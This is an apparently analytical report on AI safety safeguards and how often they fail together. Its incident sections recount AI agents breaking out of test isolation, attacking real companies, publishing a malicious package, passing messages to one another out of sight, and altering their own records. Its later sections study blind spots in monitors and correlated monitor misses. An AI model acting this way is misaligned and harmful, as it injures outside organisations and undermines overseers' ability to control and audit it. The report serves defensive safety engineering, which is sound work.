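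In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One outside partner had built all the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One error therefore removed the isolation and made the instructions false. Instructions that might otherwise have helped a model behave sensibly instead gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

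The tests had few safeguards to fall back on if isolation failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) lists precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs as the tests ran. It also says that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so a loss of containment was a cut set with one member. The earliest incident happened in January, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the open connection until July, when Anthropic searched its records after hearing of a similar accident at OpenAI.

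What limited the harm varied from case to case:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The repository's own security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that were examining new packages, but one leaked credentials that let the model into a live database.
- An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real.
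- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise included it and carried on. No safeguard stopped it, although it pursued only the task it had been given.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times but had no way to do so. It too kept to the exercise, and Anthropic has yet to investigate this case as fully as the others.

Whether the misconfiguration also disabled the models' own judgement is debatable. In July, Anthropic thought that the false instructions had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident piece by piece, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of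 its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it dropped its original plan only when told outright in a message that it was.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so broken isolation can't explain that case. The misconfiguration seems to have exposed an existing weakness in the model's judgement. An analyst should not rely on that judgement when the isolation fails. Even the research model that stopped its attack in the original run continued it in most of Anthropic's reruns.

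Anthropic also tested whether two of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. The auto-mode monitor, used in Claude Code, doesn't have access to the agent's reasoning. The offline monitor does, but it examines records afterwards and can't block anything.

| Model in the incident | Auto-mode monitor | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
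| Internal research model | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have flagged the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The offline monitor and the agent shared a component, the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that the activity was allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But removing it everywhere would have created a different gap, since the monitor probably caught the research model only because that model had noticed and described the harm.

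Each monitor did badly on a different incident, so using both would have given some warning in all three. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they suggest that a company should list what each monitor reads as well as which model it runs on.

The 7% refusal rate also matters for human review, because Claude Code calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If refusals were spread at random at that rate, three in a row would be rare, and reaching twenty would take nearly 300 actions. Anthropic suggests that the rate was so low partly because the monitor's instructions told it not to block the intended activities of such exercises. If so, the same instructions that weakened the monitor would also have delayed the human review meant to back it up.

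Different AI companies can depend on the same vendor, just as different safeguards can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A customer who buys models from two developers to avoid a shared flaw would have to check which vendors each developer uses to find such a connection.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

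At OpenAI, the weak point was an internal service that supplied software packages to test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the service had internet access, while some of the environments using it had none of their own. In July 2026, AI agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also used the service to leave messages for one another. Compromising one service had therefore defeated both their isolation from the internet and OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart from each other. OpenAI's technical report adds that, until early July, many environments had used the same credential for the service.

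Neither OpenAI's production safeguards nor its monitors of models' reasoning were running on these tests, which left security alerts and the staff who handled them. On June 27, an alert led responders to earlier activity of the same kind, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had compromised it. The responders then rebuilt it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant this was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way through.

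The rebuild fixed the flaw responders knew about, but the isolation still depended on the same service. An FMEA with a row for that service would have prompted reviewers to ask what happens if it fails in some other way. The alerts had a similar weakness, since they helped only if recipients understood them and had the authority to stop the test.

Hugging Face limited the harm. Its security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. On July 20, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

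OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour. Monitors and investigators also need accurate records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

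OpenAI has since added network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. This is close to applying the single-failure criterion to one hazard. According to OpenAI's technical report, high-risk tests now have two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. To check whether the layers are separate, an analyst would have to put them in a grid like the company's and see, for example, whether one administrator's credential can change both.

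### Shared weaknesses in training methods

When the isolation failed in these tests, much depended on how developers had trained the models to behave. Developers have several techniques for this, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, examines whether they would fail under the same conditions. The paper checks seven techniques against seven failure modes, much as the company checks its safeguards against their dependencies.

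Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems to solve, and a stronger system is trained on the results. Representation engineering alters the parts of a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing its own goals.

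| Failure mode | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
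| Training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour more widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the cheapest to use, but they share five of the seven failure modes, so any one of those five could defeat a combination of all three. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last failure mode in the table affects both. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes, but finding out whether Scientist AI can be combined with existing methods would take a lot of research, which developers may not want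 to pay for.

Dung and Mai based the table on argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. An entry means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entry won't necessarily fail on the same action.

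Dung and Mai also analyze only training methods. They chose to leave out monitoring and other controls that reduce harm from a model that has turned out badly, though they consider these promising because they work so differently. Their table therefore doesn't show whether the coding company's filter and monitor would fail together. All seven techniques are meant to make a model behave well, so the company would enter them in its grid under the base model, however many the developer had used.

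## The arithmetic of failures that coincide

The table for the coding agent used an invented figure, a 4% chance that the rule filter and the monitor both miss a dangerous deletion. Separately, the filter misses 13.4% of these deletions and the monitor misses 17%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 2.3%. If their misses overlap completely, both miss 13.4%. The reviewer stops 90% of what reaches him, so between 0.23% and 1.34% of dangerous deletions get past all the safeguards. The company's limit is 0.5%, so even when every safeguard is working, whether the company stays within that limit depends on how much the misses overlap.

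### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

For a randomly chosen harmful action, let E₁ be 1 if the first safeguard misses it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The average of E₁ is the first safeguard's miss rate, p₁, and the average of E₂ is p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is J − p₁p₂, the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the separate ones. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

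J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the chance that both safeguards miss only when ρ = 0, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses.

The joint miss rate J also has a ceiling, the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better safeguard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of the false claims they judge. With the same individual error rates, they could both be wrong on as many as 5%, which is ten times as many.

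When two models have different miss rates, the correlation ρ between their misses can't reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, ρ is at most 0.69, which occurs when the weaker model misses everything the stronger one misses. Someone who didn't know this maximum might see 0.69 and think the weaker model still caught some of the stronger one's misses.

In the company's case, the invented 4% amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.13. If the true correlation is above about 0.21, the company exceeds its limit even with every safeguard in service.

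### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement for its slats and flaps, with two programs and an automatic disconnection if their outputs differed too much. Language models have made extra versions cheap to write, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026).

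The case for N-version programming depended on multiplying failure rates. Knight and Leveson tested whether that was justified in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They also gave each program a different acceptance test of 200 random cases, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

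The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, compared with a prediction of less than one. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases. A program from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. The overlap was as large as it could be, even though the programmers worked at different universities. The correlation was only 0.59, but that is the maximum possible at these failure rates.

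About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

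Most of the programmers in the experiment had worked for less than a year outside their degrees, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They also did not conclude that having several versions is useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment in the review, a second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Having more than one version helped in every controlled experiment the reviewers knew of, but by less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would predict.

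### Hard cases

Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the mathematical consequences of this uneven difficulty in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

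Imagine that a great many teams each write a program for the same task. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. With AI safeguards, x is a harmful action and θ(x) is the share of comparable monitors that would miss it. If the company picks two monitors independently, both miss a particular action with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives:

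J = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is the miss rate of a typical monitor, so the first term is the usual product. The variance is positive unless all actions are equally hard, in which case it is zero. So when some actions are harder than others, separately built monitors will on average miss together more often than multiplication predicts, even if they share no components. If one monitor misses an action, the action is probably hard, so the next monitor is more likely than usual to miss it too.

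Suppose 90% of dangerous deletions are obvious, and any monitor misses 3.8% of those. The other 10% look like routine maintenance, and any monitor misses 71% of them. Each monitor then misses 10.5% overall. If two monitors' misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 5.2% of dangerous deletions, and nearly all of those look like routine maintenance. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1.1%.

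Eckhardt and Lee used invented distributions of difficulty to see how adding versions of a program affects reliability. In one case, the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five versions voting by majority would fail less than once in a billion runs, but when difficulty varies between inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen. Adding versions can even make a system worse, because a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority on an input that most versions get wrong. A company can avoid this by blocking an action whenever any monitor flags it, but it will then get every monitor's false alarms.

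Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that developers build by different methods. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate becomes:

J = average of θ_A × θ_B = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the probability that both fail is lower than the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory. This possibility is a reason to pair a monitor with a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as a rule filter, although the benefit depends on different actions being hard for each.

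Difficulty functions are nearly impossible to measure for conventional software, because no one writes dozens of versions of a real program. They should be easier to estimate for monitors, since a company can show the same actions to many language models and count how many miss each one.

### Shared causes and the floor they set

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model, called common shock, which attributes the overlap to a shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that check one another, as part of a proposed scale for grading auditors' independence. With probability γ, something the safeguards share makes all of them miss a harmful action. Otherwise each misses independently with probability q. For two safeguards with the same miss rate p:

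p = γ + (1 − γ)q

J = γ + (1 − γ)q²

Eliminating q gives:

γ = (J − p²) / (1 − 2p + J)

The denominator is the share of harmful actions that both safeguards catch.

Two of the monitors that Yang tested each missed 59 of the 560 actions they should have blocked (10.5%), and 29 of those misses (5.2% of all the actions) were the same for both. With these counts, γ is about 4.8% and q is about 6%. The beta factor, the share of a monitor's misses that come from the common cause, is γ/p, or about 0.46. When one monitor misses an action, the other also misses it 49% of the time, which is slightly more than the beta factor because some misses coincide by chance.

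With k monitors of this kind, the joint miss rate is γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding monitors quickly shrinks the second term but leaves γ unchanged. A third monitor lowers the joint miss rate from 5.2% to 4.9%, and adding more cannot bring it below 4.8%. The company therefore cannot meet its 0.5% limit with such monitors alone.

A safeguard that fails for different reasons could be much more useful, even if it is mediocre. Suppose it misses a share r of harmful actions, independently of the monitor. Together they miss p × r, which is below γ whenever r is less than the beta factor. Adding an independent safeguard that missed 45% of harmful actions to one of these monitors would therefore catch more of them than adding any number of similar monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the general result for auditors, but they call full independence an ideal, because reviewers that share no components may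 still find the same cases hard.

Beta factors are usually much smaller in conventional engineering. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a range of roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics, from the international safety standard IEC 61508. Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026), give typical values of 1% to 10% for dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment.

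Engineers often estimate beta factors with a checklist, because common-cause failures are too rare for the factors to be measured easily. Lundteigen adapts one checklist from a machinery standard. It gives points for separate signal cables, different technologies and designers who understand common-cause failures. A score of 35 or less means a beta factor of 10%, and a score above 85 means 1%. In one of her examples, even a beta factor of 5% makes a redundant pair almost ten times as likely to fail when needed.

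The monitors' 0.46 is about nine times the top of the IEC 61508 range, but the comparison is rough. The engineering figures mostly describe equipment that stops working, while the monitors were running normally and gave wrong verdicts. The 0.46 also depends on the common-shock model being right, which data on two monitors can't establish.

### Effective votes and equivalent layers

It can be easier to think about dependence as a number of safeguards. If n safeguards have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is:

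n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent safeguards whose average verdict would vary as much as the average verdict of the n correlated ones. The two monitors have a correlation of 0.43, so they count as 1.4 independent safeguards. Nine such monitors would count as 2.0, and an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or 2.3.

The miss rate doesn't appear in this formula, so two monitors that each miss 1% get the same score as two that each miss 50% if both pairs have the same correlation. The formula also describes averaging, so it suits a panel that pools its scores better than a set of safeguards that lets an action through only when all of them miss it.

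Yang's measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, starts from the joint miss rate instead:

n_mult = ln J / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g of harmful actions, that would have the same joint miss rate as the safeguards. For the two monitors, the result is 1.3. It would be 2 if their misses were independent, and above 2 if they tended to miss different actions.

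Two safeguards can score high on this measure and still protect poorly. Two independent safeguards that each miss half of all harmful actions score 2.0 but let 25% through. The two monitors score only 1.3 but let just 5.2% through. Unequal miss rates can also inflate the score. If one safeguard misses 50% and another 5%, and the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses, the pair still scores 1.6. Yang therefore reports the score for complete overlap next to each result. If a test finds no joint misses, the formula gives only a lower bound.

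### What data on pairs leave open

The example with obvious and disguised deletions used the same miss rates as the two real monitors, 10.5% for each monitor and 5.2% for both at once. The hard-cases model and the common-shock model therefore fit the pair equally well, but their predictions for larger sets of monitors are very different.

| Number of monitors | Joint miss rate if misses are independent | If some actions are harder | If there is a shared cause |
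|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 9 | Below 0.0001% | 0.46% | 4.8% |

With nine monitors, the company would meet its 0.5% limit in the hard-cases model but exceed it by a factor of almost ten in the common-shock model. The correlation between any two monitors is 0.43 in both models, so the formula for effective votes gives 2.0 for both. The number of equivalent layers is 2.4 in the hard-cases model and 1.3 in the common-shock model, but it differs only because calculating it requires measuring the joint miss rate of all nine monitors.

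Ghanem and Al-Bander reach the same conclusion with a smoother spread of difficulty, and credit the point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. They add that for interchangeable reviewers, common shock gives the highest floor possible for a given miss rate and correlation. The true floor for the two monitors could therefore be anywhere from zero to 4.8%.

Engineers have a similar reservation about the standard beta factor model, which assumes that a shared cause disables every device. According to Lundteigen, this assumption is reasonable for two devices but increasingly pessimistic for larger groups, because the cause may affect only some of them. One method she describes halves the common-cause contribution for three devices when any one of them can do the job alone. Knight and Leveson's programs also fit the pure common-shock model badly, since no test case made more than eight of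 the 27 fail.

A correlation between two safeguards doesn't explain why they miss the same actions. If the cause is a flaw in their shared base model, replacing the model in one of them should help. If the actions are hard for every model to catch, a replacement may miss them too, and the company would do better to limit what the agent can reach.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe failures whose likelihood varies from one input to another. In the example with disguised deletions, the two monitors miss independently within the hard group, so their correlation there is zero, but they still both miss 50% of the deletions. An attacker who could choose only hard cases would get past both monitors half the time, so the company's average of 5.2% would greatly understate the risk.

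The company has to test larger sets of monitors to tell the models apart. The models' predictions first differ at three monitors, but three may not be enough in practice. On 560 harmful actions, three monitors would jointly miss about 27 under the common-shock model and about 20 under the hard-cases model, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With nine monitors, the figures would be about 27 and 3.

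The company can also skip the models and test its complete set of safeguards. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate of at most 0.1%, with 99% confidence, takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same calculation, a limit of 0.5% takes about 920. Life-critical software has limits so low that the number of trials becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at such extreme levels. A company with a limit of 0.5% can avoid that assumption by testing the complete set, provided that its test actions resemble the ones its agent will propose.

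## What measurements show about safeguards built on similar models

The two monitors in the previous section, which each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and shared about half of those misses, come from Yang's October 2026 study of agent safeguards. That study is the closest available test of the coding company's arrangement. Other researchers have measured shared errors in models that answer exam questions, compare sentences or refuse harmful requests. Some of those studies cover far more models, but their results apply less directly to monitors.

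### One rule filter and four monitors

Yang tested a rule filter and four monitors on 1,119 agent actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. The monitors were three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They saw each proposed action but not its human-written description, because the descriptions often revealed the correct label. A miss means failing to stop one of the 560 actions labelled block.

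| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitors | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule filter and one monitor | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The filter and the monitor shared seven misses, while the two monitors shared 29. Misses were clearly correlated in all six pairs of monitors, with a median error correlation of 0.34. In the four pairs that combined the filter with a monitor, the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Although the filter is slightly worse than the monitor when each is used alone, pairing a monitor with the filter works much better than pairing it with a second monitor.

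Yang also measured how many more dangerous actions would be caught by adding either the rule filter or a fourth monitor to a set of three monitors. When a verdict of "review" counted as a miss, the rule filter caught 86 dangerous actions that the three monitors had let through, and a fourth monitor caught 22. These figures are totals across all four ways to choose three monitors from four, so the same action can count more than once.

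Making one safeguard more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the whole set. Yang added a pack of extra rules for cloud systems to a filter, which lowered the filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But with three monitors also in place, exactly the same dangerous actions got through as before, so a company that looked only at each safeguard's own miss rate would have wrongly seen the pack as a clear improvement. Nearly all the actions the pack newly caught came from one collection, and all four monitors already caught every one of those. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught nine that sets of three monitors had missed. Yang tested only one rule pack, so extra rules may be more useful elsewhere.

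### How far the filter's result extends

The low joint miss rate depends partly on where the test actions came from. Yang drew them from three collections, all from the project that built the filter. The developers had tuned the filter on one collection and had added missing rules after seeing some of its failures on another. The filter missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two. On the third, whose subjects the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87, the 52.9% mentioned at the start.

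Independence has limited value in a filter that misses half of what it should catch, because the filter also lets through about half of what its partner misses. When "review" counted as a miss, the filter with a monitor beat two monitors in all twelve of Yang's comparisons on the collection that the developers had used to add rules, but in only one on the unfamiliar collection. The company should therefore test its filter on commands like those its own agent issues, including some that the people who wrote the rules have never seen.

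Yang also tried a collection of risky scripts from another research team. The filter missed 431 of 558, and the three monitors tested each missed between 336 and 407. These rates may be so high partly because Yang treated every script as one that should be blocked and therefore counted a warning as a miss. The filter's misses still overlapped less with the monitors' misses than the monitors' misses did with each other. But the overlap between the filter and each monitor was about halfway between independence and complete overlap, whereas on Yang's own collections their misses had been close to independent.

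Even on those collections, Yang could not establish independence statistically. Finding no significant correlation is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when a pair has only seven misses in common. Before collecting new verdicts from the Claude monitors, Yang set a stricter standard, under which Yang had to show that a monitor's odds of missing an action differed by less than a factor of two between actions the filter missed and actions it caught. None of the four pairs met this standard. Three had too few misses in common to meet it even if their misses had been perfectly independent. For the filter and GPT-5.5, the true odds ratio could have been anywhere from about a third to ten.

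Yang dropped a looser standard, a correlation below 0.30. All four of the filter's pairs met it, but so did a pair of monitors whose misses were clearly related, and Yang had said in advance that meeting a standard would prove nothing if such a pair could also meet it.

### What changed with the scoring and the model version

GPT-5.5 was the monitor that referred 47 dangerous actions to a person by answering "review". The scoring of those answers changed five of Yang's conclusions:

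| Measurement | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its error correlation with the other monitors | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the filter and a monitor clearly beat two monitors | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions it catches as a fourth monitor | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in pairs that include it | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

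In every row, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better or more distinctive. Without a reviewer to handle its referrals, its miss rate is seven times as high and its misses overlap more with those of the other monitors. The company has to account for both changes when it calculates the effect of losing human review.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the monitors, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded which model had replied. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% in the collection used to tune the filter. Yang had planned to use only the version that answered most often, but this would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the main analysis kept both versions.

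Yang could not explain the substitutions. If something similar happened to a company that used two versions of a model as separate monitors, both monitors might end up running on the same version. The company might not find out unless it recorded which model produced each verdict.

Model versions can also differ greatly in accuracy. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions. When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, it missed only 21 but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Yang also changed how the actions were delivered, so the model may not account for the whole difference. The pattern of overlap barely changed between the tests. Monitors still missed many of the same actions as each other, while the filter missed mostly different ones.

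### Does a different vendor help?

Yang reports no advantage from using monitors from different vendors to avoid shared misses, although the sample is small enough that a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. The test added a monitor from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections. With "review" counted as a miss, the DeepSeek monitor's correlations with the other four monitors were between 0.40 and 0.50, which is typical of pairs from a single vendor.

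In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel, asking nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors were again correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

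The nine-judge panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent. An engineer who assumes that monitors reach their verdicts independently would be far too confident in a command that all of them approve.

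Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

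Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, which might explain some of the overlap. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli's panel decides by majority, which is a bigger difference from the company's case. A company that blocks an action when any monitor flags it can benefit from a second monitor even if adding it wouldn't improve a majority vote.

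Gorbett and colleagues measured something closer to a joint miss rate. They gave 15 models from five families true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. Besides reading the models' answers, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

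False agreement changed so little because, by the formula for the joint miss rate, about half of it is the product of the separate error rates, which a lower correlation does not reduce. The probes had less false agreement than the models' written answers, 9.1% compared with 13.3%, because they made fewer errors, even though their errors were at least as correlated. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. This range is much wider than the difference between families, so a company would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

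The best evidence for mixing model families comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study in which models checked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand's colour. The study combined seven models, each from a different family, with three prompts to make 21 judges. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts, so the mixed group made about a fifth fewer errors. No single judge beat the full panel, although in Kohli's tests on two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The errors of SynthAVE's 21 judges still had an average correlation of 0.36, so the judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

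These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies make different comparisons. Scarinci et al. compare switching to a different model with giving the same model a new prompt. Kohli and Gorbett et al. both compare models from different families with different models from one family. Using a second model seems to help more than rewriting the prompt, and choosing one from another company seems to add only a little more.

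A much larger survey also found that models with a shared origin are somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the difference for models from the same company was only 2.2 points.

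Choosing monitors from different companies also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. On that second leaderboard, a Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

### Shared errors in more capable models

More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate, even after controlling for company and architecture.

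Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that similarity between models rose with accuracy. They compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy, and accounts for the probability each model assigns to every answer. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind a company would use as monitors.

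Replacing two monitors with better ones can make a company safer even if the new monitors' errors are more correlated. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will miss the same 8.8% of dangerous actions. If monitors built on better models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both will miss only 3.1%. But multiplying the individual miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of about two for the old pair and twelve for the new one.

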